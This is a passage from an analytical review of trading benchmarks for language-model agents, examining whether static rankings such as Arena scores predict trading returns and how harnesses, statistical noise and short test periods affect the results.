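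The assumption can also fail when many small accounts use the same model. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency. All ran the same Qwen model and could trade only 12 different tokens. On the third day, 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour. They couldn't communicate, but each purchase added to the trading volume and price momentum that the next agents saw.

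A model's return in a small test may be a poor guide to what it would earn if thousands of people used it. When many people make the same trades, early buyers push up the price that later buyers pay, and people selling at the same time push it back down.

### A model in a harness

All these tests measure a model together with its harness, the software that supplies its data, tools, memory and prompts and carries out its orders. LiveTradeBench uses the same harness for all 21 models, so differences in their results can't come from using different software. But the same harness can still suit some models better than others.

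LiveTradeBench's Polymarket prompt instructs models to bet only when the expected gain exceeds trading costs, although the test charges none. A model that follows this instruction closely will skip bets that it expects to be profitable in the simulation. The stock prompt instructs models to diversify and consider turnover, but the public leaderboard ranks them by profit. In a rising market, a model that ignores these instructions and buys a few fast-rising shares could finish above one that follows them.

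Small changes to a harness can greatly change how agents trade. While preparing the event with 3,505 agents, the team moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of agents' explanations mentioning fees rose from 3% to 74%. Wang found that a single rule about holding cash cut the share of an agent's account held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of options trading, the average maximum drawdown roughly tripled when agents could no longer see their own portfolios.

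Harnesses also differ in how much work they leave to the model. LiveTradeBench puts prices and news into the prompt. In *AI-Trader* (2025), agents must find all information with tools, so a poor result there may come from poor searching rather than poor judgement about investments.

Coding tests give mixed evidence on whether the harness matters more than the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and each model came first in one harness. However, they had chosen models that scored similarly and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate, which makes a large ratio more likely. The leading model in each harness also won by only 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so some of the changes in ranking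 may be due to chance.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the harness had almost no effect on success in a different coding test. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. These percentages are for single attempts, where differences between tasks dominate, so they aren't directly comparable with variances in average scores. But they suggest that changing the harness won't always change a ranking.

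### Agent Market Arena

Qian and colleagues designed Agent Market Arena to compare harnesses as well as models. They combined four agent frameworks, their term for harnesses, with five models: Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of its past trades. TradeAgent imitates a trading firm, with analysts who debate before a trader decides. HedgeFundAgent combines the views of characters based on famous investors, and DeepFundAgent draws on news, price patterns and its own record.

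Each combination traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether in August and September 2025, after practising on data from the previous three months. Once a day it chose to buy, sell or hold. The day's return was the price change multiplied by 1 for "buy", −1 for "sell" and 0 for "hold". "Hold" therefore means leaving the market, which matches the definition in the prompt, but elsewhere the paper describes it as keeping the current position.

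Qian and colleagues conclude that the framework affected profits more than the model did. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) repeats this finding, but the published results support it unevenly. For example, Qian and colleagues describe InvestorAgent's results on Tesla as tightly clustered, but its returns range from 10.6% with Gemini to 40.8% with GPT-4.1.

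HedgeFundAgent is a bigger problem because its return, volatility and drawdown on each asset are the same to two decimal places with all five models. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to how it combines signals from 16 sub-agents. But five different models seem unlikely to produce identical results on four assets for two months if their answers affected the trades. The framework may not have used the models' answers, or the setting that switches models may not have worked.

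*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and chance differences between repeated runs. Agent Market Arena reports only one result for each combination of model and harness, so interaction can't be separated from chance. The table shows the shares of variation in Agent Market Arena's published cumulative returns that are due to the model and to the harness, calculated with and without HedgeFundAgent. The remainder is interaction and chance combined.

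| Asset | Framework, all four | Model, all four | Framework, without HedgeFundAgent | Model, without HedgeFundAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 71% | 4% | 51% | 10% |
| BioMarin | 83% | 7% | 33% | 36% |
| Bitcoin | 34% | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| Ether | 86% | 1% | 27% | 6% |

When all four frameworks are included, the choice of framework explains more of the variation than the choice of model on every asset. Without HedgeFundAgent, this is true only for Tesla and Ether. The model then explains more on BioMarin and Bitcoin, but this doesn't show that models matter more there. If the results for the five models and three remaining frameworks were random, the model would still explain 29% of the variation on average, and the framework 14%.

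The runs may not cover the same days. Together, the cumulative and annualised returns for Tesla imply that the runs range from 14 daily returns for one combination to 51 for another. Agent Market Arena shows that results can vary a great deal between frameworks, but not how much of that variation would recur.

### Ranking models when the harness matters

In their paper on harnesses, Zhang and colleagues recommend two ways to compare models fairly. An evaluator can run every model in the same harness, as LiveTradeBench does, which gives a clear ranking for that harness only, or run every model in several harnesses and report how often the ranking changes. The second method requires more runs, but it can show whether a model's rank depends on the harness.

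Results from a fixed harness are enough for someone who plans to use that harness, but they don't establish that one model is the better trader in general, or that static rankings fail to predict trading ability. A static ranking might agree with trading results in one harness and disagree with them in another.

The Tesla results in Agent Market Arena show how large the difference could be. In InvestorAgent, GPT-4.1 came first, followed by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In TradeAgent, Gemini came first and GPT-4.1 last, with the other three in the same order. A static ranking identical to the InvestorAgent order would have had a rank correlation of −0.6 with the TradeAgent order. Each combination was run only once, so the swap may be partly or wholly chance.

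## What static rankings have predicted about trading results

Several studies claim that static rankings fail to predict trading results, but few publish benchmark and trading scores for the same models, and even fewer calculate the correlation between them. LiveTradeBench does both and covers the most models.

### Arena scores and returns

Yu and colleagues compared the Arena scores of 21 models with their results after 50 trading days. In stocks, score and return were almost unrelated (a Spearman correlation of 0.054). On Polymarket the correlation was −0.38, so the models that Arena's voters preferred tended to earn less. The text describes both figures as correlations with return, but the plots show the Sharpe ratio. The discrepancy hardly matters in stocks, where the two measures rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but the rankings differ somewhat more on Polymarket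 (0.87).

Correlations from 21 models are imprecise. To estimate the margin of error, statisticians usually convert a correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

They then add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), which is 0.46 for 21 models, and convert both ends back to correlations. The 95% interval is about −0.39 to 0.47 in stocks and −0.70 to 0.06 on Polymarket.

Both intervals include zero. The stock interval also includes 0.43, the average correlation that Süß and Kretzschmar cite between general intelligence and success at managing simulated systems. If the true correlation were 0.4, a test with 21 models would fail to distinguish it from zero more than half the time. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the models as unrelated, but four come from Anthropic and four from OpenAI.

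All 21 models made money in stocks. Their returns ranged from 1.8% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B to 6.3% for GPT-4.1, a spread of 4.5 percentage points. In Wang's replays, the average gap between two runs of the same model was larger than that. Returns varied much more on Polymarket, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 20.5% and 17 of the 21 models lost money, with losses of up to 57.6%.

Arena's scores could have done little to predict how OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 would trade. The two models were nearly tied on its sample leaderboard, but in stocks, o3 earned 6.0% and DeepSeek-R1 earned 2.1%. On Polymarket, o3 lost 54.8% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 13.2%.

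Yu and colleagues also checked whether the timing of the models' decisions mattered by recalculating returns as if each account still had its holdings from several days earlier. Longer delays generally reduced returns, by about 2 percentage points on Polymarket, but a two-day delay raised stock returns very slightly. The models' daily changes to their stock portfolios therefore seem to have earned little, leaving little for a static ranking to predict.

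LiveTradeBench is good evidence that a high Arena score doesn't guarantee good trading, but much weaker evidence that Arena scores are no help in predicting trading results. Yu and colleagues also treat Arena scores as a measure of general ability, and a ranking based on exam questions might have given a different result.

### Whether trading tests agree with each other

LiveTradeBench gives little sign of a general trading ability that a static ranking could predict. Between its two markets, stocks and Polymarket, the rank correlation of models' results is 0.06 for Sharpe ratios and 0.17 for returns. GPT-4.1 ranked first by return in stocks but 15th on Polymarket, and o3 ranked second and 20th. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, was one of the few to do well in both, ranking fourth in stocks and third on Polymarket.

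Such low agreement limits how well any one ranking can predict results in both markets. If two sets of results correlate at c, no third ranking can correlate above √((1 + c) / 2) with both. For the two sets of Sharpe ratios, this limit is 0.73, even for a ranking drawn up afterwards to fit both markets.

The disagreement might simply reflect the difference between shares and bets on events. A second test of large American companies allows a closer comparison. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, replayed 82 trading days from March to June 2025 for 13 models. Each model started with $100,000, could trade 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index, and went through the whole period three times. Seven of the models also took part in LiveTradeBench:

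| Model | Average return in StockBench | Return in LiveTradeBench, stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| o3 | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 5.3% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.5. By the same formula, no ranking of these seven models could have a correlation above about 0.5 with both. With only seven models, the interval is wide, from roughly −0.9 to 0.4. The two tests also used different months, companies and harnesses. Still, choosing a model by its results in one of these tests would have given no advantage in the other.

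Model rankings under StockBench's own rules also changed with the market period. Chen and colleagues compared a falling market (January to April 2025) with a rising one (May to August). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from last place in the falling market to first in the rising one. Static scores stay the same across both periods, so a ranking based on them can't match both results.

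The number of available stocks affected returns more than the choice between Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. With five stocks, Kimi K2 lost 4.6% and GPT-OSS-120B lost 5.7%. With ten, they gained 3.2% and 2.5%. The two models' returns never differed by more than 2.3 points with the same number of stocks, but changing that number moved each model's return by up to eight points.

### Financial exams and reasoning models

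Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on financial questions doesn't necessarily lead to good trading. They argue that models that do well on financial exams mostly fail to beat a strategy of buying equal amounts of each stock and holding them. However, they don't publish exam scores for the 13 models, so nobody can calculate a correlation from their results.

StockBench's results don't support the second half of that argument. Eight of the 13 models earned more than the simple strategy's 0.4%. The lowest return, −2.8%, came from GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of the two GPT-OSS models. The results therefore don't rule out a link between static scores and returns.

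Both papers also conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have no clear advantage in trading. Yu and colleagues write that o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed to outperform the other models and traded too erratically. But o3 came second of 21 models in stocks. The paper's example of instability is a yearly volatility above 140% on Polymarket, which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had, while o3 had 97%. In stocks, those same two models had the lowest volatility of all 21.

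The fairest comparison is between two versions of the same model. In LiveTradeBench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did worse than the standard version in both markets. In StockBench, the reasoning version earned slightly more (2.5% against 2.4%) but had a larger maximum drawdown (14.9% against 11.2%). Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models made fewer arithmetic errors when working out how many shares to buy but more often gave answers in the wrong format, which may explain the mixed results. These results are too inconsistent to show whether reasoning helps or harms trading.

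### Exam scores in a seven-week contest

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, compared models' trading results with their average scores on four conventional benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning), SWE-bench (software problems), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model traded American shares and funds every hour from 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026, using $10,000 of simulated money and news and financial data it searched for itself.

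Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average benchmark score of 77.2 and earned 0.7%. GPT-5 scored 73.5 and lost 1.0%. DeepSeek-V3 had a lower score but gained 14.2%, compared with 4.3% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Jiang and colleagues call this a "capabilities-performance paradox".

The paradox rests on very few results. The paper discusses four models, and if they had finished in random order, there would have been a 50% chance that the winner came from outside the top two on any earlier ranking. The two high scorers also finished in the order their benchmark scores would predict.

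Jiang and colleagues attribute the results to GPT-5 and Claude repeating the market consensus, which prices already reflected, and falling back on rigid, short-sighted reasoning when they had too much information. Both models sold as prices fell and missed much of the recovery, whereas DeepSeek-V3 bought at low prices.

This explanation came from reviewing the models' decisions after their results were known. Explaining why a model missed a recovery is easy once prices have recovered. If prices had kept falling, the same sales might have looked like good risk control.

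LiveTradeBench covers other weeks, and in its stock rankings GPT-5 came third of 21 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came 16th. If following the consensus is a lasting weakness of GPT-5, it did little harm between August and October. The comparison is rough because the contests used different harnesses and perhaps different versions of DeepSeek.

The paper's own benchmark allows another check. A model receives an investor's profile and a set of news events, chooses an investment and gives its reasons. A strong language model then scores how closely the reasons follow the events and how plausible the logic is.

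| Model | Event coherence, out of 5 | Logical plausibility, out of 5 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 4.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 3.8% |

There is little evidence here that poor reasoning explains poor returns. DeepSeek-V3 fits that explanation, but Qwen3-Max had by far the lowest score for event coherence and the second-highest profit. The rank correlation between event coherence and profit is 0.4, and a random ordering of four models would produce a correlation at least that high nine times in 24. The scores for logical plausibility are too similar to explain the differences in profit. Similarly, in *LiveMACE* (2026), Grok 4.20 had the highest return in a test of tool use but the lowest score for its tool calls.

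Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. For example, GPT-5 and Claude both bought Japan's TOPIX share index after news on 4 October 2025. GPT-5's trade had lost 15.67% by 11 October, and Claude's had gained 0.70% by 18 October. If both bought the same fund, its price must have fallen by almost 16% in one week and risen by about 19% in the next, which is very unlikely for a broad index.

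### The Hong Kong currency test

For six weeks from April 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong had ten models trade currencies, precious metals and the S&P index at live prices. Each model started with $100,000 and the same tools and leverage settings. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen earned 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude was among the models with substantial losses.

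The business school had previously evaluated the reasoning of language models, and it says the trading results "do not fully align" with that evaluation. It adds that models which excel at reasoning, factual questions or coding don't necessarily do best in real markets. Both statements would be true at any correlation below 1. A ranking that correlated at 0.8 with returns would be very useful to someone choosing a model, but its top model could still easily fail to earn the highest return. Without a published correlation, readers can't tell from the currency test whether the link is strong but imperfect or doesn't exist.

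The models also took very different risks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns, while GPT-5.4 took small positions that limited both gains and losses. Part of the spread in returns therefore reflects the size of the bets. The announcement credits Qwen with the highest return in one place and Kimi K2.5 in another. HKU Business School warns that six weeks capture only one set of market conditions and can't establish long-term investing ability.

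One version of DeepSeek came first in the seven-week contest in American shares, and a later version came last in the currency test. A static ranking that placed DeepSeek near the top would have seemed to predict trading results well in January but poorly by summer.

### Professional tasks and simulated trading skill

*TraderBench* (2026) also correlates trading scores with results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval is closer to paid work than an exam is, but each task is still separate. GDPval results had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with the combined score for options and cryptocurrency trading, and 0.16 with the cryptocurrency score alone. Pearson correlations take account of the size of the gaps between models as well as their order.

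*TraderBench* concludes that professional work and trading under difficult conditions require fundamentally different capabilities. A correlation of 0.36 doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. Even with 20 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.69, which includes both no link and a fairly strong one.

Problems with the static scores may also explain the low figure. In this study, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 63.1 on the professional tasks, while the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 48.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 29.2. Few other rankings would put the three in that order, so something other than professional ability, such as the format of the answers, may have affected the scores. Across nine of the models, the professional scores range from 15 to 85 but the trading scores all lie between 44 and 55, so small errors in the trading scores could easily change the models' order.

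### Larger models that earned more from news

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study in which models read news but didn't manage money. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, trained five language models on news about American companies from 2010 to 2023. For each article, a model estimated the probability that the company's shares would beat the market over three trading days. A sixth method counted positive and negative words from a financial dictionary.

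Each day, a fixed rule bought the fifth of stocks with the most favorable estimates and shorted the fifth with the least favorable. Each trade cost 0.05% of its value and was limited to 10% of the stock's daily volume. The final test covered 190,236 articles from June 2024 to January 2026.

| Method | Size (parameters) | Accuracy | Sharpe ratio | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 78.7% | 2.85 | 180% |
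| OPT | 1.3 billion | 76.3% | 2.45 | 155% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 74.8% | 2.25 | 120% |
| BERT | 110 million | 72.8% | 1.95 | 88% |
| FinBERT | 110 million | 71.3% | 1.75 | 64% |
| Dictionary | none | 50.3% | 0.68 | −9% |

The six methods rank in the same order by accuracy, Sharpe ratio and return. Kirtac reports that the order stayed the same at trading costs from zero to 0.5%, with different holding periods, and when the 50 largest stocks were excluded.

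Better reading comprehension also seems to have helped the larger models. Llama 3 was 5.6 percentage points more accurate than FinBERT on articles with simple positive or negative wording, and 10 to 11 points more accurate on articles with negation, contrasting clauses or statements about the future. Counting favorable words is not enough to judge an article that, for example, reports strong sales but warns of falling margins.

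Computing limits could change which model is the best choice. Llama 3 took 112 milliseconds per article, while RoBERTa took 9.4 and used less than a tenth of the memory. An investor who must process a large stream of news quickly might reasonably choose RoBERTa, even though Llama 3 earned more in the test.

Kirtac's results don't show that a general ranking predicts trading success. Accuracy means predicting which shares will beat the market, and the portfolio bets on those same predictions in the same months, so a close match between accuracy and profit is partly a result of the test's design. The models also range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters, so they differ in ability much more than the leading models of any one year do. And the fixed rule set all position sizes and timing, so a model could not overreact to a loss or abandon a plan.

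The exact figures also need caution. The dictionary's reported accuracy of 50.3% is impossible, because accuracy must lie between a method's success rates on rising and falling shares, which for the dictionary are 51.1% and 52.4%. Its average gain of 0.08% a day is also hard to reconcile with a 9% loss over 20 months. In a smaller replication with public news, Llama 3's accuracy fell to 61.2% and its Sharpe ratio to 0.92, though it still beat the dictionary.

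Even so, the study gives a plausible account of when better language skills could improve trading results. They helped when the models differed greatly in ability, the task was mainly reading, and the result combined a very large number of small bets. Contests between agents usually meet none of these conditions.

### Results with newer models

Trading studies tend to lag behind the models people use. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on trading Chinese shares from March to June 2026, but the best-known models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, already had successors when the paper appeared in November. Returns ranged from −3.6% to 10.8%, compared with 1.7% for buying and holding equal amounts of each stock. GPT-5.1 made no trades in 246 opportunities, so its return was zero, which placed it above every model that lost money. The paper does not report static benchmark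 scores alongside the returns.

*LiveOption* found negative typical returns in all of its options tasks. In its test of trading around company earnings, only the widest gap remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Most of the apparent differences in that test are too uncertain to fairly test whether a static ranking predicts trading results.

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, by replaying past market data. Each model writes a program that scores 3,042 Chinese stocks every day, and the test's software buys the 75 with the highest scores. A model can try up to five programs on data from 2022 and 2023 before it submits one, which then runs unchanged on data from 2024.

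GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 51.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 51.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.3 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 40.9. This broadly fits static rankings, since Astra also shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability. But each score comes from the model's best level of reasoning effort, which Qian and colleagues picked after seeing the results for 2024.

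Returns depended heavily on the effort level. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 29.4% at low effort, gained 4.4% at medium and lost 11.2% at high. Six of the nine models did best below the highest effort level. If one setting can change a model's return by more than 30 percentage points, a table with one return per model is a poor measure of ability.

Only one of the 38 combinations of model and effort level, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, beat the market's return of 17.1%, earning 18.4%. Its program had ranked 30th of the 38 on the data from 2022 and 2023. The program that scored best on that data, from GPT-6 Astra at low effort, earned 2.3% in 2024.

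Quant-Arena also shows how a program can predict stock returns without turning that skill into profit. It measured the correlation between each program's stock scores and the next day's returns, averaged over the year. Across the 38 runs, this measure had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with annual return. The measure covers all 3,042 stocks, but the account holds only 75, so a program can score the market well overall and still buy the wrong stocks. For six of the nine models, the stocks in the second or third tenth of the ranking did better than those at the very top.

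Memory may also have affected these results, because models released in 2026 may have learned from their training data how Chinese shares moved in 2024. Qian and colleagues withheld that year's prices from the models during the test, but they couldn't remove anything the models had already learned.

### Static scores and similar behavior

Static scores may predict other features of trading better than they predict profit. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) uses MMLU-Pro and Arena scores and finds that more capable models behave more alike in a financial task, which matters when many investors rely on them.

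Suppose each agent's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have an average correlation of ρ. If a very large group averages its estimates, the variance of the group's error is ρσ², because only the independent parts of the errors cancel out. With σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.25, the group's variance is 1. If better models reduce σ² to 3 but raise ρ to 0.5, the group's variance rises to 1.5, so the group makes larger errors even though each agent is more accurate.

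A ranking based on returns would not show this effect because it measures each model separately. Similar behavior would also make returns harder to rank, since small differences in timing can decide the order if the leading models hold nearly the same portfolios.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the studies with their static measures and results. A dash means that the entry doesn't apply or that no figure has been published.

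| Study | Models | Length | Runs per model | Static measure | Correlation or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, US stocks | 21 | 50 trading days, live | 1 | Arena score | 0.054 (95% interval −0.39 to 0.47) |
| Yu and colleagues, Polymarket | 21 | 50 trading days, live | 1 | Arena score | −0.38 (95% interval −0.70 to 0.06) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 4 discussed | 7 weeks, live | 1 | Average of four benchmarks | Two high scorers earned less than DeepSeek-V3 |
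| Chen and colleagues | 13 | 82 trading days, replay | 3 | Financial exams, without scores | — |
| HKU Business School | 10 | 6 weeks, live | 1 | Earlier reasoning evaluation | Orders differ, no correlation given |
| *TraderBench* | At least 10 | — | — | GDPval | 0.36 overall, 0.16 for cryptocurrency |
| Kirtac | 5, plus a dictionary | 20 months, replay | — | Accuracy in predicting returns from news | Same order |
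| Qian and colleagues, Quant-Arena | 9 | 1 year, replay | 1 per effort level | — | GPT-6 Astra first, but effort level changes the order |

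## Luck in trading results and its effect on the correlation

Most studies that compare static rankings with trading results give each model one account and a few weeks to trade. In that time, luck can easily give two equally good traders different results. It also tends to push the correlation between trading results and static scores towards zero. The size of both effects depends on how long the test lasts, how many models take part and how similar their portfolios are.

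### The margin of error of a Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio calculated from a few weeks of returns is only an estimate of a strategy's long-run ratio. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the size of the error under several assumptions about returns. In the simplest case, each day's return is an independent draw from the same distribution. If daily returns have volatility σ, the average of T of them has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing by σ gives a standard error of about 1/√T for the daily Sharpe ratio, and multiplying by √252 converts it to a yearly figure:

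standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio ≈ √(252 / T) = 1 / √(years observed)

Volatility is also an estimate, but at the Sharpe ratios in LiveTradeBench's stock test, this raises the standard error by less than 1%.

LiveTradeBench lasted 50 trading days, or about 0.2 years, so the standard error of a model's Sharpe ratio is about 2.24. The 21 models' Sharpe ratios in stocks run from 0.60 to 2.64, a gap smaller than one standard error. GPT-4.1's leading score of 2.64 has a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 7.0, so 50 days are too few to show that its strategy would beat government debt in the long run.

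Results from real agents agree with the formula. Wang estimated the margin of error for 26 runs, each covering about a year of trading, by resampling their daily returns. The median 95% interval was 3.9 units wide, and the formula gives 3.92 (2 × 1.96 × 1).

Trading more often doesn't reduce this error by itself. A model that trades every 15 minutes produces many more returns in 50 days, but each return covers a shorter period, and the two effects cancel out. Only a longer test or a strategy with a higher true Sharpe ratio makes the result clearer.

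Real returns can violate the formula's assumptions. When one month's return helps to predict the next, the usual way of converting a monthly Sharpe ratio to a yearly one is wrong. Lo found that this could overstate a hedge fund's Sharpe ratio by up to 65%, and that correcting it could change the ranking of funds dramatically. The problem is probably smaller for large listed shares, although their turbulent days also tend to cluster.

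### Comparing models with similar portfolios

A standard error of 2.24 overstates the uncertainty in a comparison between models, because the same market movements affect all of them. All 21 models in LiveTradeBench chose from the same 15 stocks in the same weeks, and none could bet on a fall. When shares dropped sharply on 10 October, every model lost money. A good ten weeks for American shares raises all the Sharpe ratios and has little effect on their order.

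If two models' daily returns have a correlation of c, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is approximately

2.24 × √(2 × (1 − c))

For unrelated returns this is 3.17. It falls to 1.00 at a correlation of 0.90, 0.71 at 0.95 and 0.32 at 0.99.

Yu and colleagues don't report how closely the models' returns moved together, so any value of c is an assumption. Other evidence suggests c could be high. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks from February to November 2026. When each of the three gave a "buy" or "sell" for the same stock, all three said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By a standard formula, three such models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent advisers.

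Two models can recommend the same stocks but earn different returns because they own very different amounts of each. In LiveTradeBench, GPT-4o concentrated on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, while GPT-5 spread its money more widely. Zhang also left out "hold" recommendations, which may hide some disagreement. A return correlation between 0.90 and 0.98 seems plausible for models that can only buy from a short list of large companies, but this is a guess.

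An evaluator who has the daily returns can test whether two models' Sharpe ratios differ. In *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) recommend building thousands of artificial histories from blocks of real days. Each day's returns for the two models stay together, which preserves their correlation, and the blocks preserve runs of turbulent days. The evaluator recalculates the difference in Sharpe ratios for each history and uses the results to build a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the two ratios count as different. Ledoit and Wolf developed this method because the usual test is invalid when extreme returns are more common than a normal distribution implies, as they are in most markets.

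### How noise shrinks a correlation

We can estimate the reliability of LiveTradeBench's stock results from the assumed return correlation. The Sharpe ratios of the 21 models have a variance of 0.40. The chance variance of a single Sharpe ratio is 252/50, or 5.04. If every pair of models has a return correlation of c, a fraction c of this chance variance is common to all the models, and the remaining 5.04 × (1 − c) contributes to the differences between them. At a correlation of 0.95, this remainder is about 0.25, so the reliability is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.40, or about 0.37.

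The attenuation formula shows what this does to a correlation with static scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of static scores × reliability of trading results)

Suppose the static scores are perfectly reliable and their true correlation with trading ability is 0.5. Their expected correlation with trading results is then 0.5 × √0.37, or about 0.30. A study with 21 models would get a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time.

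The table repeats the calculation for other return correlations. It assumes independent, normally distributed daily returns, the same correlation between every pair of models, and a true correlation of 0.5 between static scores and trading ability.

| Correlation between models' returns | Variance due to chance | Reliability | Expected correlation with static scores | Chance of detecting it with 21 models |
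|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | No estimate above zero | — | — |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 27% |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 58% |
| Perfect measurement | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 64% |

At a return correlation of 0.90, chance alone would produce more spread than the models showed, so the results are no evidence that any model was better than another. The same is true at any correlation below about 0.92. Even at 0.95 the evidence is borderline, because 21 equally good models would show at least this much spread about one time in 20.

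Better measurement would help only up to a point, because 21 models is a small sample. If noise reduces the expected correlation to 0.30, an evaluator would need more than 80 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

LiveTradeBench's near-zero correlation with Arena scores in stocks is therefore compatible with Arena scores being a good guide to trading ability, no guide at all or a misleading one. Dividing both ends of the correlation's 95% interval (−0.39 to 0.47) by the square root of the estimated reliability, 0.37, gives a range of about −0.64 to 0.77 for the true correlation. The real range is wider because the reliability is itself a rough estimate.

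The models' Sharpe ratios varied much more on Polymarket than in stocks, with a variance of 3.24. That could reflect larger differences in ability, but the models also had more freedom to make unrelated bets. Reliability would be 0.53 if the correlation between their returns were 0.7, and 0.22 if it were 0.5. If the correlation were below about 0.36, chance could account for the whole spread. These figures are rougher than those for stocks because the price of a bet can jump when news arrives.

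### Noise in static scores

Static scores also vary by chance. *Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026) gave 11 models 30 multiple-choice questions about the results of simulated trading strategies. Each model answered the set ten times without being able to run code. The standard deviation of a model's score over the ten runs ranged from 1.1 to 8.0 percentage points.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in one run but averaged 64.3%, which put it in sixth place. If that run had been its only result, it would have ranked above the two leaders, which both averaged 73.0%.

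The 11 averages have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If single runs typically differ from a model's average by 5 points, the reliability of one run is about 0.75. Using single-run scores in the earlier example would lower the expected correlation with trading results from 0.30 to 0.26. Averaging ten runs would raise the reliability to about 0.97 and remove nearly all of this drop in correlation.

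Repeated runs can't show whether another set of questions would rank the models differently. Zhao and Raissi also tested the 11 models once on 38 harder questions, selected because GPT-5.4 couldn't answer them without running code. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.70, so the choice of questions affected the ranking, but the order was still broadly similar.

Repeated runs can quickly reduce noise in static scores, because no model took more than about eight minutes to answer the 30 questions. This noise is also a small part of the problem in LiveTradeBench, because the models' scores differ widely and the margins of error on the sample Arena leaderboard are too small to affect the correlation much.

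### How long a test would have to run

The information ratio measures how consistently a strategy beats a benchmark, such as a stock index. It is the strategy's average return above the benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return, and like the Sharpe ratio, it is usually a yearly figure. After Y years, a strategy's expected lead over the benchmark, measured in standard errors, is its yearly information ratio × √Y.

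By convention, a lead is statistically significant when it reaches 1.96 standard errors. Luck can hide a real lead, so for an 80% chance of reaching that level the expected lead has to be about 2.80. Solving for the length of the test gives

years needed ≈ (2.80 / information ratio)² ≈ 7.85 / (information ratio)²

Distinguishing skill from luck takes about 31 years of trading results for a strategy with an information ratio of 0.5. It takes almost eight years for a ratio of 1, which would be exceptional for a professional fund if it lasted, and nearly two years for a ratio of 2. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so most models would be obsolete long before such a test ended.

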